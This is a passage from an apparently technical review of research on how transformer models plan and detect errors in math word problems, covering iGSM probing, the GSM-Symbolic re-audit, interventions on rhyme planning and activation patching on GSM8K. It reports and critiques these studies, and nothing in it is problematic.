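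Another test, which would need only a large model's written solutions, is to check whether the unneeded quantities it computes cluster on the chain to the original end point. Puduppully and colleagues found a strong bias of this kind in their network. Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded quantities it computed lay on that chain, although only 18% to 28% of the available ones did. There is no obvious reason for a large model that has seen few iGSM problems to share this bias, so finding it there would be surprising and worth explaining. If the unneeded quantities were spread evenly, the large model would probably just be computing whatever it could.

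### Irrelevant facts that may be relevant

In a better-known argument about large models, researchers also inferred the cause of a mistake too quickly. In October 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark made by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generating 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell somewhat on the variants, and much further when the researchers added a clause they intended to be irrelevant. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 94.9% to 63.0% with the added clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns instead of reasoning.

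Apple did not release the questions with the added clauses, so a re-audit in March 2026 used new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, which produced 945 usable items. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One clause that failed said that three of a basketball player's baskets were found on review to be worth two points instead of three, so a solver might reasonably subtract three points. One that passed mentioned unpaid days off in February in a question about a later month.

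With all the clauses included, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study. On the 117 questions that passed, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most two percentage points, which could be due to chance. The models had apparently been treating ambiguous facts as relevant, which is often right when someone mentions them.

This is good evidence about the new questions but weaker evidence about Apple's, which may have been less ambiguous. The filter could also be biased, because a language model may approve exactly the clauses that language models easily ignore. Claude Opus 4.6, a more lenient second judge, passed 36% of the clauses, and the drop was still within chance, so this bias is probably not the whole explanation.

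iGSM has an advantage here. Its dependency graph settles which quantities affect the answer, so no reasonable reading makes a distractor relevant. A model that gets an iGSM problem wrong has made a mistake, even if the cause of the mistake remains unknown.

The smaller drop, on variants with only new names and numbers, is also less solid than it first appeared. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change. The variants also contained somewhat larger numbers than the original problems, which explained the change in four of the eight. For five of the eight, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats. GPT-4's iGSM scores come from a single prompt format, so they too may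 depend partly on the prompt.

### Right answers from invalid solutions

The scores for large models in this section count only final answers. Puduppully and colleagues measured how misleading this can be, using their retrained 12-layer network and a program that checks every step. A solution is valid if each step uses only quantities defined earlier, takes exactly the inputs the problem prescribes and gets the arithmetic right, and the last step defines the quantity in the question. The network had trained on problems of up to 15 operations, and they tested it on 4,096 problems at each length.

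| Operations | Right answer | Right answer and valid solution | Share of right answers with an invalid solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 68.1% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 53.2% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% |

Within the training range, a right answer almost always comes with a valid solution. At 23 operations, nearly a third of the right answers come with an invalid solution, so counting only right answers misses much of the decline. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* reports a similar limit in a model trained on problems of 2 to 15 operations. The model did well in that range, but its accuracy dropped sharply between 16 and 22 operations.

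The figure of 31.6% probably overstates the amount of bad reasoning. Of the 750 solutions behind it, the program couldn't parse 352, some of which may have failed only because of formatting. In another 234, a wrong input led to the right value, but some of those steps may be sound. In the manatee problem, for example, the number of salivary glands per manatee equals the number of manatees in the salt marsh. A solver can add either number to the 18 ilea, but the program accepts only the glands. In another 143 solutions, a wrong value definitely appeared but didn't affect the final answer. These alone are 6% of the right answers.

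An invalid solution is more likely to reach the correct answer by chance when there are fewer possible answers. The GPT-4 test had only five, so invalid solutions would often have reached the correct one, and GPT-4 was probably even worse at reasoning through these problems than its scores suggest. GSM-∞ has no modulus, so this should be less of a problem there. Zhou and colleagues also scored only final answers, although their graphs contain the information needed to check each step.

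Puduppully and colleagues also tested whether a network needs its written steps. They trained one network on problems paired with solutions to unrelated problems, each followed by the right answer to the original problem. It learned to write irrelevant solutions and still answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly. Another network, trained to give only the answer, reached 88%.

Most of those problems were short. The network trained on mismatched solutions correctly answered nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with 11 and 20% of those with 15. The network trained on proper solutions correctly answered almost all of the long problems, so the written steps clearly help there. On short problems, a network can do the whole computation internally, regardless of the steps it writes.

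The argument from similar mistakes uses GPT-4's written solutions as evidence of its hidden reasoning. GPT-4's steps are probably much more informative than those of the network of about 100 million weights, because GPT-4 did not learn from deliberately mismatched solutions. But most GSM8K problems take only three or four operations, and at that length even the small network could find the answer without useful written steps. A large model's solution to such a problem may therefore reveal little about how the model found the answer, and researchers have to examine its activations to find out.

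## Planning before writing

Here, a network plans if its activations encode which later steps it will need before it writes them. The first evidence for planning on iGSM is that Ye and colleagues found almost no unneeded quantities in the network's correct solutions to questions of the kind used in training, even when the problems were longer than any it had trained on.

Davis rejects nearly everything else in the paper but accepts this result and calls it rather interesting. He thinks the further claim about planning adds nothing, because a system couldn't reliably write the shortest solution without working out the whole solution first. That doesn't follow, because a network could find the steps one at a time. To write a good first step, it has to find one quantity that the answer depends on and that it can already compute. It could then repeat the search at each later step without ever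 having a full list of the quantities it needs. This takes some looking ahead, but much less than Davis supposes. Since both methods would produce short solutions, the network's activations could show which one it uses, which the written text can't.

### Asking a network about one quantity

An ordinary probe answers one fixed question about its input, such as whether a sentence is about the past. For iGSM the researchers wanted to ask about any quantity in a problem, and there are roughly 100,000 possible names. They therefore devised V-probing (the V stands for variable), in which the name becomes part of the input. To test whether the network can tell that Riverview High's film studios are irrelevant to the number of backpacks at Central High, the experimenter takes these steps:

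1. Cut the text off after the question, before the first line of the solution.
2. Append a start marker, the words "Riverview High's Film Studio" and an end marker.
3. Run the pretrained network with its weights frozen, and take the last layer's activations at the end marker.
4. Feed them to a linear classifier, which outputs "needed" or "not needed".

The classifier only computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold, so it can't trace a chain of dependencies by itself. The markers and the bare name don't resemble anything in the pretraining text. To help the network process them, the researchers also train a small correction to the input embedding, the table that converts each token into the 768 numbers that enter the first layer. The correction has rank 8, so it can shift those numbers in only eight independent directions.

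The control experiment used the same classifier and correction, trained on a network with random weights. The probe did much worse there, so the signal depends on what the network learned in pretraining.

When the question came at the end of the problem, the probe was correct for 99.8% of quantities in medium problems with 15 operations and 99.6% in hard problems with 21, the longest lengths in training. At the longest test lengths, 23 and 32 operations, it was correct for about 95%. When the question came at the beginning, its accuracy stayed above 99% at all of these lengths. Further probes between the sentences of the solution could identify which quantities the network had already computed, their values, and which quantities it could compute next.

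Ye and colleagues' probe adds a quantity's name after the question, and the network processes that name through all its layers, with the whole problem available to attention. High accuracy therefore shows that the network can compute whether a quantity is needed once it has the name. They draw the stronger conclusion that by the end of the problem the network "already knows the full list of necessary parameters". The network might already have had such a list, or it might have computed each answer only when given the name. The control can't distinguish these cases, because a random network can do neither.

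The probe is also more substantial than "reading" suggests. On medium problems it trained for 100,000 steps, as many as the network's own pretraining, though on half as many examples per step. Its correction to the embedding also changes how every word of the problem enters the network, not only the appended name. None of this undermines the basic claim that a small transformer can tell needed from unneeded quantities before it writes a step.

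### Dependencies that no solution uses

Another probe tests whether one quantity depends on another, directly or through a chain. The researchers appended the names of both quantities to the problem before any question appeared. Most pairs are unrelated, so always predicting "no" would be right 83% of the time. They therefore scored related and unrelated pairs separately, and the probe was right on about 98% or more of each, even for quantities that turned out not to matter for the question.

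The training solutions never compute an unneeded quantity, so Ye and colleagues argue that a network can fit the data without knowing what such quantities depend on. The network learns these dependencies anyway, which they describe as possibly the first evidence of a language model learning skills beyond those its training data requires, and as a preliminary sign of where the generality in artificial general intelligence could come from. Davis replies that they have mistaken the task, because the network is trained to predict the next token, not to solve the problem, and knowing the dependencies probably helps with prediction.

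The way iGSM builds its problems supports Davis. The network trains on the problem text as well as the solutions, and the generator never makes dependencies circular. If the number of film studios depends on the number of backpacks, the sentence that defines the number of backpacks can't mention the film studios. A network that tracks dependencies can rule out such continuations. It can also better predict the question, which in training always asks for the end of the main chain.

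The dependencies help with the solution too. When the question comes last, the network has to process every sentence before it has any information about which quantities matter. Its work on those sentences remains available later, so it can trace all the dependencies first and then use the question to select the relevant ones. This makes the skill useful for the training task, so it isn't surprising that the model learns it. A model trained on natural text could benefit in the same way, since GSM8K problems usually end with the question, but this isn't evidence that such a model does the same.

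### When the question changes

Resampling the question makes both the probe and the written solutions worse. The table gives results for hard problems that the generator built with 21 or 32 operations.

| Position of the question | Question | Probe accuracy, 21 operations | Probe accuracy, 32 operations | Unneeded quantities per correct solution, 21 operations | The same, 32 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
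| After the problem | original | 99.6% | 95.5% | about 0 | about 0 |
| After the problem | resampled | 89.6% | 92.0% | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Before the problem | original | 99.8% | 99.3% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Before the problem | resampled | 96.6% | 97.2% | 0.30 | 0.42 |

An average of one unneeded quantity in every three solutions is still very few, since a network that computed everything would write many more. The ability to leave out unneeded quantities clearly extends beyond the questions in training, but it is no longer nearly perfect when the question asks about a quantity that isn't at the end of the main chain.

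Ye and colleagues then checked whether the two kinds of error coincide. For each unneeded quantity that the network wrote, they looked up how the probe had classified it before the first step. On hard problems with the question last, the probe had classified 76% to 83% of these quantities as needed, although it misclassified only 8% to 10% of quantities overall. On medium problems the figure was 51% to 68%. They conclude that unnecessary steps come from errors in the network's mental planning, some of which are detectable before it writes anything. Davis objects that knowing when an error arises doesn't explain why it does.

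There are other reasons for doubt. A hard problem can involve 25 quantities, so an error rate of 10% means two or three wrong verdicts per problem. The network wrote only about one unneeded quantity for every three correct solutions, so most of the wrong verdicts had no effect on the text. Moving the question to the front removed about two-thirds of the probe's errors but hardly any of the unneeded steps. The probe may have caused some of the errors, because it was trained on original questions and might misread activations that the network uses correctly. The network may also make a rough selection at first and correct it as it writes, which would be looser planning than making a finished list.

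The bias toward the original end point that Puduppully and colleagues found could also produce both kinds of error, misleading the probe and adding steps to the solution, without either error causing the other. Testing this would require changing the activations to see whether the solution changes, but Ye and colleagues only read them.

### What a prompt gives away

No published study appears to have run the necessity probe, which tests each quantity in a word problem separately, on an open model. Several groups have studied more broadly what open models encode before they write.

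Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained probes on eight open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, four base models and four fine-tuned for chat. Each probe, a neural network with one hidden layer, used the model's activations just before the first word of its response to predict a property of the whole response. For GSM8K and for MATH, a collection of harder problems, that property was the number of steps in the solution. The predictions correlated strongly with the actual counts for the chat models and more weakly for the base models. Probes trained on one collection also worked on the other, though less accurately.

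The models' activations also predicted other features of a response, such as which animal would appear in a story and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. The researchers compared model sizes for response length and story animals, and in both cases larger models within a family gave better predictions. When the researchers asked the models to estimate the length of a response, the estimates were far less accurate than the probes' predictions. So a model may be unable to report information that its activations contain.

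However, the number of steps is a weak substitute for a list of steps. Longer word problems usually take more steps, so a probe can predict the number fairly well from length alone. The problem is worse on GSM8K, where almost no information is irrelevant and a rough count of the stated facts is close to the number of steps. The model could therefore support such a prediction without separating needed facts from unneeded ones, which is what planning means on iGSM. Dong and colleagues found that the signal was weak in the early layers and strongest in the middle ones, so the probe isn't just picking up the raw words, but a count of facts would also take a few layers to compute.

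Evidence from a similar probe supports the worry about length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) studies a probe that predicts, from the last token of a programming task, whether the model's first attempt will pass its tests. Prompt length alone predicted success better than chance.

### Answers that arrive at the last step

A larger study seems to point the other way. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 12 tasks and concluded that their planning is short-sighted. One model was Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, used as released. The other was Qwen2.5-7B, which they first trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. They regarded the second model as an upper bound because of this training and because its solutions were shorter and more decisive.

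They probed every token of the chain of thought. At each layer, a small trained adapter transformed the activations and then predicted either the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning, or the final answer. They turned GSM8K and other open-ended problems into multiple-choice questions so that every task had a fixed set of answers.

The clearest result comes from Parity, a task in which the model decides whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Both models counted through the digits. In the fine-tuned model, the probe's probability for the right answer was 0.51, about chance, after the second-to-last digit and 0.97 after the last one. In Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.94 at the same point. Even with only one digit left to count, and that digit visible in the prompt, the probe could not predict the answer from the activations. On Cycle, where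 the model decides whether two points in a network of arrows belong to the same loop, the answer likewise appeared only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

On the multiple-choice general-knowledge benchmarks CommonsenseQA and MMLU, however, the probe did well above chance from the first few tokens. It was less accurate than the same model answering directly without a chain of thought, so the early signal seems to be a first impression rather than finished reasoning. Even so, when the researchers let Qwen3-32B skip its chain of thought whenever the probe's early prediction had high confidence, the model did so on 16% of the CommonsenseQA questions and none of the Parity problems, and average accuracy fell by only 0.03 points.

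When predicting the text itself, the probe had the right token among its top five guesses more than half the time for the next two positions, but less often after that, except on tasks such as Parity, where the solutions follow a rigid pattern. Predictions of total length were poor on most tasks. They were better on Parity, but there the length of the reasoning follows the length of the input, which is the same shortcut that could have inflated Dong and colleagues' figures.

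### Needing a step and knowing its result

Much of the apparent conflict with iGSM comes from differences in what the probes predict. On Parity, the model has to check every digit, so the necessary steps are obvious from the start. But a plan to check every digit contains no information about whether the count will be even or odd. An answer probe would therefore stay at chance until the end, whether the model had a complete plan or none.

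The same holds for iGSM. A solver can see that Central High's backpacks depend on the number of film studios and the number of backpacks in each without knowing that these numbers are 7 and 22. Ye and colleagues never claimed that their networks have the answer in advance. In their probe for values, the correct label for a quantity is "not yet computed" until the solution reaches it. In Puduppully and colleagues' work, the network that learned to write irrelevant steps failed on most long problems, which also suggests that networks of this size can't compute long answers before they write.

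Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of knowledge are also separate in open models. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) covers Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion. To separate setting up the right calculation from carrying it out, the researchers gave the models some problems with numbers and others with variables, where the answer is an expression such as x − y. They also looked inside three of the models on simple problems of one or two steps, and found that the models first form an abstract version of the problem and then calculate. Such short problems need little planning, but they are enough to show that a model can identify the operation before it computes the answer.

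The results on length are harder to reconcile with the iGSM findings. If a model had a full list of the steps ahead, a probe should be able to estimate roughly how many there are from its activations. Cycle is a close comparison because the length of the reasoning depends on the path between two points, and finding that path resembles tracing which quantities an iGSM question depends on. Xu and colleagues found that their probe could not estimate this length reliably, even in the model they had trained on the task. This is evidence against a complete plan, although a network might encode which points lie on a path in a form that a probe for length can't use.

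How the models write may explain part of the difference. Dong and colleagues asked for solutions that began with "Step 1:" and got short ones, while Qwen3-32B wrote more than 7,000 tokens per problem on average. A model that can try an approach in its output and abandon it has less need to choose the right steps in advance. Ye and colleagues note that hidden planning becomes less necessary if a model writes out its backward reasoning, such as "to get X I first need Y". Their training solutions didn't allow this, so a model trained on iGSM has to plan internally, whereas a reasoning model can do some of its planning in the text.

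### Changing a planned word

Even a perfect probe shows only that a model represents some information, not whether the model uses it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes this limit of its own probes, which recover the type of arithmetic in each GSM8K step. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information with an intervention, in which they change the activations while the model is running and see whether the text changes.

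The best-known interventions on planning concern rhyme. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Before the model began the second line, the researchers found active features (patterns in the activations that each respond to one recognisable thing) for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also inserted planned words they had chosen into 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the inserted word. So at least one natural-text model can choose a word in advance and write toward it, though the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

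*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of evidence into a general test. A feature counts as planning only if it points to a word that the model will write later, and if suppressing the feature early changes the next token, alters the text in between and removes the later word. If the feature matters only just before the word appears, the model is improvising.

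By this test, Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about 2 billion weights, improvised its rhyme for the same couplet. It ended its line with "a crunchy habit", and none of its features met both conditions. Features for the sound of the rhyme and for compulsion ("had to grab") seem to have combined at the last moment to produce "habit". A model can therefore write a good rhyme without planning it, so the output alone isn't enough to infer a plan.

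The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues studied 60 short programming tasks that the model solved. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. As the model was about to write a comma, a feature already pointed to the "1" that would later select the second element. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, never wrote the "1" and failed the task. The model switched between planning and improvising from task to task, and sometimes from one token to the next. The version without instruction tuning also planned, but less effectively, so the model seems to learn planning in pretraining and refine it in later training.

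Some cases are less convincing than others. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, the earliest feature that counted as a plan for a "2" in the final formula was in the first layer, on the word "find" in the instructions. The model has done almost no computation by the first layer, so this feature may reflect an association with the task rather than a plan for the formula. The test can also miss plans, because it recognises only features that point to a specific word. It might miss a decision to subtract in the next step, for example.

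Later work on rhyme suggests that planning varies with model size and model family. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compared probes at the line break with probes at the first word of the next line. If a model chooses its rhyme at the break, the line-break probes should have an advantage. In the Gemma-3 family, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion weights to 38 at 27 billion. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that Qwen-3 models also plan more successfully as they get larger, but use little planning to complete couplets. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that an intervention at the line break could change the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly the same size.

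These results rule out the claim that language models in general plan their rhymes, but they are compatible with some model families doing so above a certain size. Planning a rhyme is also a modest task, since it targets a single word, while the iGSM networks sort a dozen or more quantities into needed and unneeded. Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other.

### Interventions on word problems

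*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) is the closest test on actual word problems. They mainly study Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers, and also report replications on smaller Qwen and Gemma models. They argue that the model processes a problem in four stages, at successively deeper layers. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. By layer 22 the model has removed the story details, and by layer 36 it has determined the operations, (x − y − z) × u. It fills in the numbers at layer 40 and reaches the answer, 18, at the end.

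Probes supported three of these stages. Qu and Gomes had the model answer without written steps and probed the position just before the answer. The probes could read names from the story in the early layers, but their accuracy fell to about chance at layer 22. The numbers became readable at layer 40, and the answer became readable after that. Qu and Gomes had no correct label to train a probe on for the remaining stage, the choice of operations, because a person can write the same calculation in many equivalent ways and the model might use any of them.

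They turned instead to activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They paired problems that had the same story, numbers and length, but one needed one more operation than the other. They used 3,763 pairs in which the model solved both problems correctly. In one experiment, they took the problem with the extra operation, replaced the activations on its text at a single layer with those from its partner, and let the model write its solution. When they replaced activations before layer 22, the model behaved as if it had read the partner problem. By layer 36, the replacement had only about a fifth of that effect.

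So the model extracts the required operations from the problem mostly before layer 36, and this information affects its answer. Qu and Gomes describe this as the formation of a plan. But the experiment only shows in which layers the extraction happens, and leaves open when it happens during the solution. The model processes every later token through the same layers and can draw on the problem again each time, so the result would look much the same whether it chose all its operations before the first step or chose each one when it got there.

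Their other patching experiment bears more directly on necessity. They gave the model the longer problem and a solution that lacked the extra step. Then they replaced the activations on the solution's last token with those from the partner problem, for which that solution was complete. This had almost no effect at layer 30, but at layer 36 it made the model nearly as ready to stop and give its answer as it was on the partner problem. The activations at that token therefore encode whether a needed step is still missing, and this information affects whether the model stops. This is the best causal evidence so far that a large open model tracks necessary steps, but it comes from the end of a solution, not the beginning.

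Qu and Gomes also looked for the parts of the model that go wrong when a problem includes an irrelevant clause, examining attention heads, the components that move information between positions, in layers 23 to 36. They selected 297 heads whose use of the irrelevant clause pushed the model either toward or away from using it. Switching off all 297 reduced accuracy from 100% to 2% on ordinary problems that the model had solved. Switching off the same number of random heads in other layers left accuracy at 98%. Two annotators, who didn't know which heads were off, classified a sample of the failures. They judged that in 91% of them the model had interpreted the problem correctly but used the wrong operations or left some out, compared with 10% for the random heads.

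Strengthening heads could also correct mistakes. The researchers doubled the output of the 134 heads that pushed against the irrelevant clause, and the model then solved 51% of the problems that the clause had made it fail. Doubling a similar number of random heads fixed 19%, which shows how often almost any disturbance corrects a wrong answer. Doubling the heads that pushed toward the clause also helped, fixing 33%. Qu and Gomes explain that doubling a head changes everything it does, not only its response to the clause.

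They call these heads a compact set, but Llama-3.3-70B has 64 heads per layer, so 297 is a third of all the heads in those 14 layers. The random heads came from outside those layers, so the comparison doesn't show whether a different third of the heads inside them would do equal damage. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the irrelevant clauses and a person chose among them, but the earlier audit found that many clauses like these can be read as relevant, so some of the failures may have been reasonable interpretations. The experiments make it likely that choosing operations depends heavily on the middle layers, but they don't isolate a mechanism that separates needed facts from unneeded ones.

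Researchers could still test this directly, despite the lack of a correct label. Every sensible formula for Janet's income uses the same four numbers, and none uses the age of her ducks. A probe for one quantity at a time would therefore have a definite right answer, and a generator such as GSM-∞ could supply the labels. Researchers could then change the model's encoding, at the end of the question, of a single unneeded quantity and see whether the model writes a step for it. Nobody appears to have tried this on an open model, or on the iGSM networks, where it would be easier.

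## Recognising errors

An iGSM network can't erase what it has written. In the problem about Central High's backpacks, a solution that opens with "Define Central High's Film Studio as" is already wrong, because that quantity is the sum of two others that the network hasn't computed yet. A quantity is ready once everything it directly depends on has been computed. Naming one that isn't ready is the most common mistake Ye and colleagues found in their networks. Although the training solutions never contain such a step, the network's activations often show that a quantity isn't ready once its name appears in the solution.

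### The readiness probe

Ye and colleagues reused their method for testing planning. They applied it between the sentences of a solution, training the probe to predict whether a randomly chosen quantity was ready to be computed. The probe was correct about 99% of the time, even at the longest test lengths.

They then looked at the network's own mistakes. The network tried 4,096 problems at each length. For every solution whose first mistake was naming a quantity that was not ready, they checked whether the probe flagged that quantity as not ready. The table shows results for problems with the question at the end.

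| Problems | Probe accuracy over all quantities | Solutions that first went wrong at an unready quantity | Of these, flagged by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 20 operations | 99.3% | 227 | 172 (76%) |
| Medium, 23 operations | 99.0% | 667 | 473 (71%) |
| Hard, 28 operations | 99.1% | 224 | 128 (57%) |
| Hard, 32 operations | 98.9% | 670 | 419 (63%) |

Across all the conditions they tried, including problems that begin with the question, the probe flagged between 57% and 77% of these mistakes.

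A coin toss would catch nearly as many mistakes, but it would also flag half of the sound steps. The probe wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the ready quantities that the answer didn't require. A flag is therefore strong evidence of a mistake, while the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the step is sound.

### How a high average hides the hard cases

Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 10,000 unready quantities. Of these, 9,900 are easy, because most of their inputs are plainly missing, and the probe gets 9,840 of them right. The other 100 are confusing, perhaps because only one input is missing, and the probe gets 60 of them right. Its overall accuracy is 99%. But the quantities the network names by mistake all come from the confusing 100, where the probe is right only 60% of the time. Even if the probe had failed on all 100, its overall accuracy would still have been 98.4%.

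These numbers are invented, but the real figures probably differ for the same reason. Most randomly chosen quantities are unlike the ones the network wrongly picks. Whatever leads the network to pick a quantity that isn't ready can also mislead a probe that relies on the network's activations.

The network can name a quantity that isn't ready, even when its activations show that it isn't. Ye and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network's attention has to cover many candidates before it writes a name but can focus on one afterwards. This is plausible, since checking one candidate is easier than choosing among twenty, and the network needs to look up the inputs anyway to write the rest of the step. But they didn't test this explanation. Their probe also supplies the name between special markers, which is similar but not identical to the point where the network has just written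 "Define Central High's Film Studio as".

The two papers also interpret the same figures differently. Part 2.1 emphasises the mistakes the probe misses, and attributes them to activations that wrongly mark the quantity as ready. Part 2.2 emphasises the mistakes the probe catches, and describes the network as "regretful" after making them. Both descriptions can be true because they apply to different mistakes.

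Davis's objection that locating a mistake doesn't explain it applies here too. He is right about the missed mistakes, because saying that the network treated a quantity as ready doesn't explain why it did. The caught mistakes are even less well explained, since the network made them although its activations could be used to mark the quantity as unready. The probes do show that the network, once given a quantity's name, computes a good deal about whether that quantity is ready. An outside program can use this information to catch most of the network's mistakes of this kind, whatever their cause.

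### Retry upon regret

Ye and colleagues built such a program and called the method "retry upon regret". After each sentence of the solution, the program runs the readiness probe on the quantity the network has just named. If the probe flags it, the program deletes the sentence and the network generates another, partly at random so that it doesn't repeat the same one. The program allows at most ten retries per solution.

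On medium problems with 23 operations, this raised accuracy only from 78% to about 80%. It did slightly better than beam search, a standard method that keeps several partial solutions and continues the most probable ones. Beam search relies on the network's own probabilities, so the probe may pick up some information beyond the network's confidence in its words. However, a gap of about two percentage points is only weak evidence for that.

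The mistakes that the probe misses only partly explain why the gain is small. At 23 operations, the probe flagged the first mistake in 473 of 4,096 solutions. If the network had repaired each of these and made no later mistakes, accuracy would have risen by more than 11 percentage points.

Each retry also gives a mistake another chance to get past the probe. Suppose that at a difficult step the network names an unready quantity 80% of the time, and that the probe flags 70% of these and none of the ready ones. Out of 100 attempts, 20 are right and pass, 56 are wrong and flagged, and 24 are wrong and pass. More than half of the steps that pass will therefore be wrong, however often the network retries. With a perfect detector, only the 20 right ones would pass.

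Accuracy rose much further with a perfect detector, which is possible because the generator tracks which quantities are ready. So the network can often find the right step if something reliably rejects the wrong ones. False alarms also lower accuracy somewhat, since they use up retries on correct steps.

Because the original probe took so much training, Ye and colleagues built a version that needed less. It also reached 99% accuracy, after training on about 100 million tokens, or 0.25% as many as the network's pretraining used. But this version makes small changes to the network's attention in every layer, which alters how the network processes the text. Its accuracy is therefore better evidence that a network can learn to detect errors with little training than that the unaltered network already detects them.

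### Correct and incorrect answers in reasoning models

Reasoning from open models has no ready-made label for each step, so many studies use the correctness of an answer instead. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Five were Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by its R1 model, and the sixth was QwQ-32B. Such models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again. The researchers split the text at these words and had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract and grade the answer in each part. They then trained a probe on the activations at the end of each part to predict whether that part's answer was correct.

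They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random correct answer higher than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The table shows how well probes for the 8-billion-weight Llama model transferred between GSM8K, the harder MATH collection, problems from AIME (a demanding school competition) and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles.

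| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH. Probes trained on math do poorly on logic puzzles, but even the probe trained on the puzzles reaches only 0.67 on them. That probe does better on math than on the puzzles, although its probabilities for math answers are unreliable. Small differences in the AIME column mean little because it covers only 30 problems.

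Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to decide when the model should stop. On MATH, stopping as soon as the probe was at least 85% confident in an answer saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. The model had been rechecking many answers even though its activations already indicated that they were probably correct, so it wasn't making full use of this information.

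These results show that the activations help predict success, but not that the probe detects errors. Models tend to get hard problems wrong, so a probe can get a good AUC partly by recognising hard problems. The savings could also come from stopping early on easy problems. The probes even had some success well before the model had written the answer they were supposed to judge, when there may not have been any error to detect.

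The researchers reported accuracy as well as AUC for these early predictions, but this average can mislead too. The probe was right 79% of the time at the end of a part and about 65% of the time a tenth of the way through. About 77% of the model's answers on MATH were correct, so a program that always predicted "correct" would be right about as often as the probe was at the end of a part. The AUC of 0.84 is much better evidence of a signal.

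The signal was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of the same size that was not trained on long reasoning. That model gives only one answer per problem, so its probe had fewer training examples, which may explain part of the difference. Still, long reasoning includes a lot of rechecking, and training on it may strengthen the signal. The iGSM networks had no such training, so the positive results from reasoning models only partly support the idea that ordinary pretraining alone teaches a model to detect errors.

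### Mistakes in addition

Arithmetic allows a more direct test, because a researcher can compare what the model is about to write with the correct answer. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B additions of two three-digit numbers and probed its activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the sum. One probe predicted the first digit the model would write, and another predicted the correct first digit. Each was right more than 90% of the time in the later layers, even though the model got half of the additions in the data wrong. The researchers predicted an error when the two probes disagreed. This detector and similar ones mostly exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

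A probe for the correct digit might be adding the numbers itself instead of reading the sum from the model. Sun and colleagues checked this and found that the numbers to be added were already readable in layer 5, while the probes could find the sum only in much later layers. The probes are therefore unlikely to do all of the addition, but the researchers concede that the probes may be refining partial information about the sum. Even so, a disagreement between the two predictions comes closer to detecting an error than a general forecast of failure does.

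The detectors also transferred to word problems. Detectors trained on bare sums were right about 85% of the time on GSM8K problems that needed only addition. These problems had new numbers, and every step was written as an equation. A test on another model, Phi-3, gave similar results. But the fixed format makes the task easier than in ordinary prose, and both tasks involve only addition.

Sun and colleagues then asked the model to redo the 200 steps that their best detector had flagged, 178 of which were wrong. With the best prompts, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. As with retry upon regret, a fairly accurate detector led to only a small improvement, because the model usually couldn't produce the right sum on a second try.

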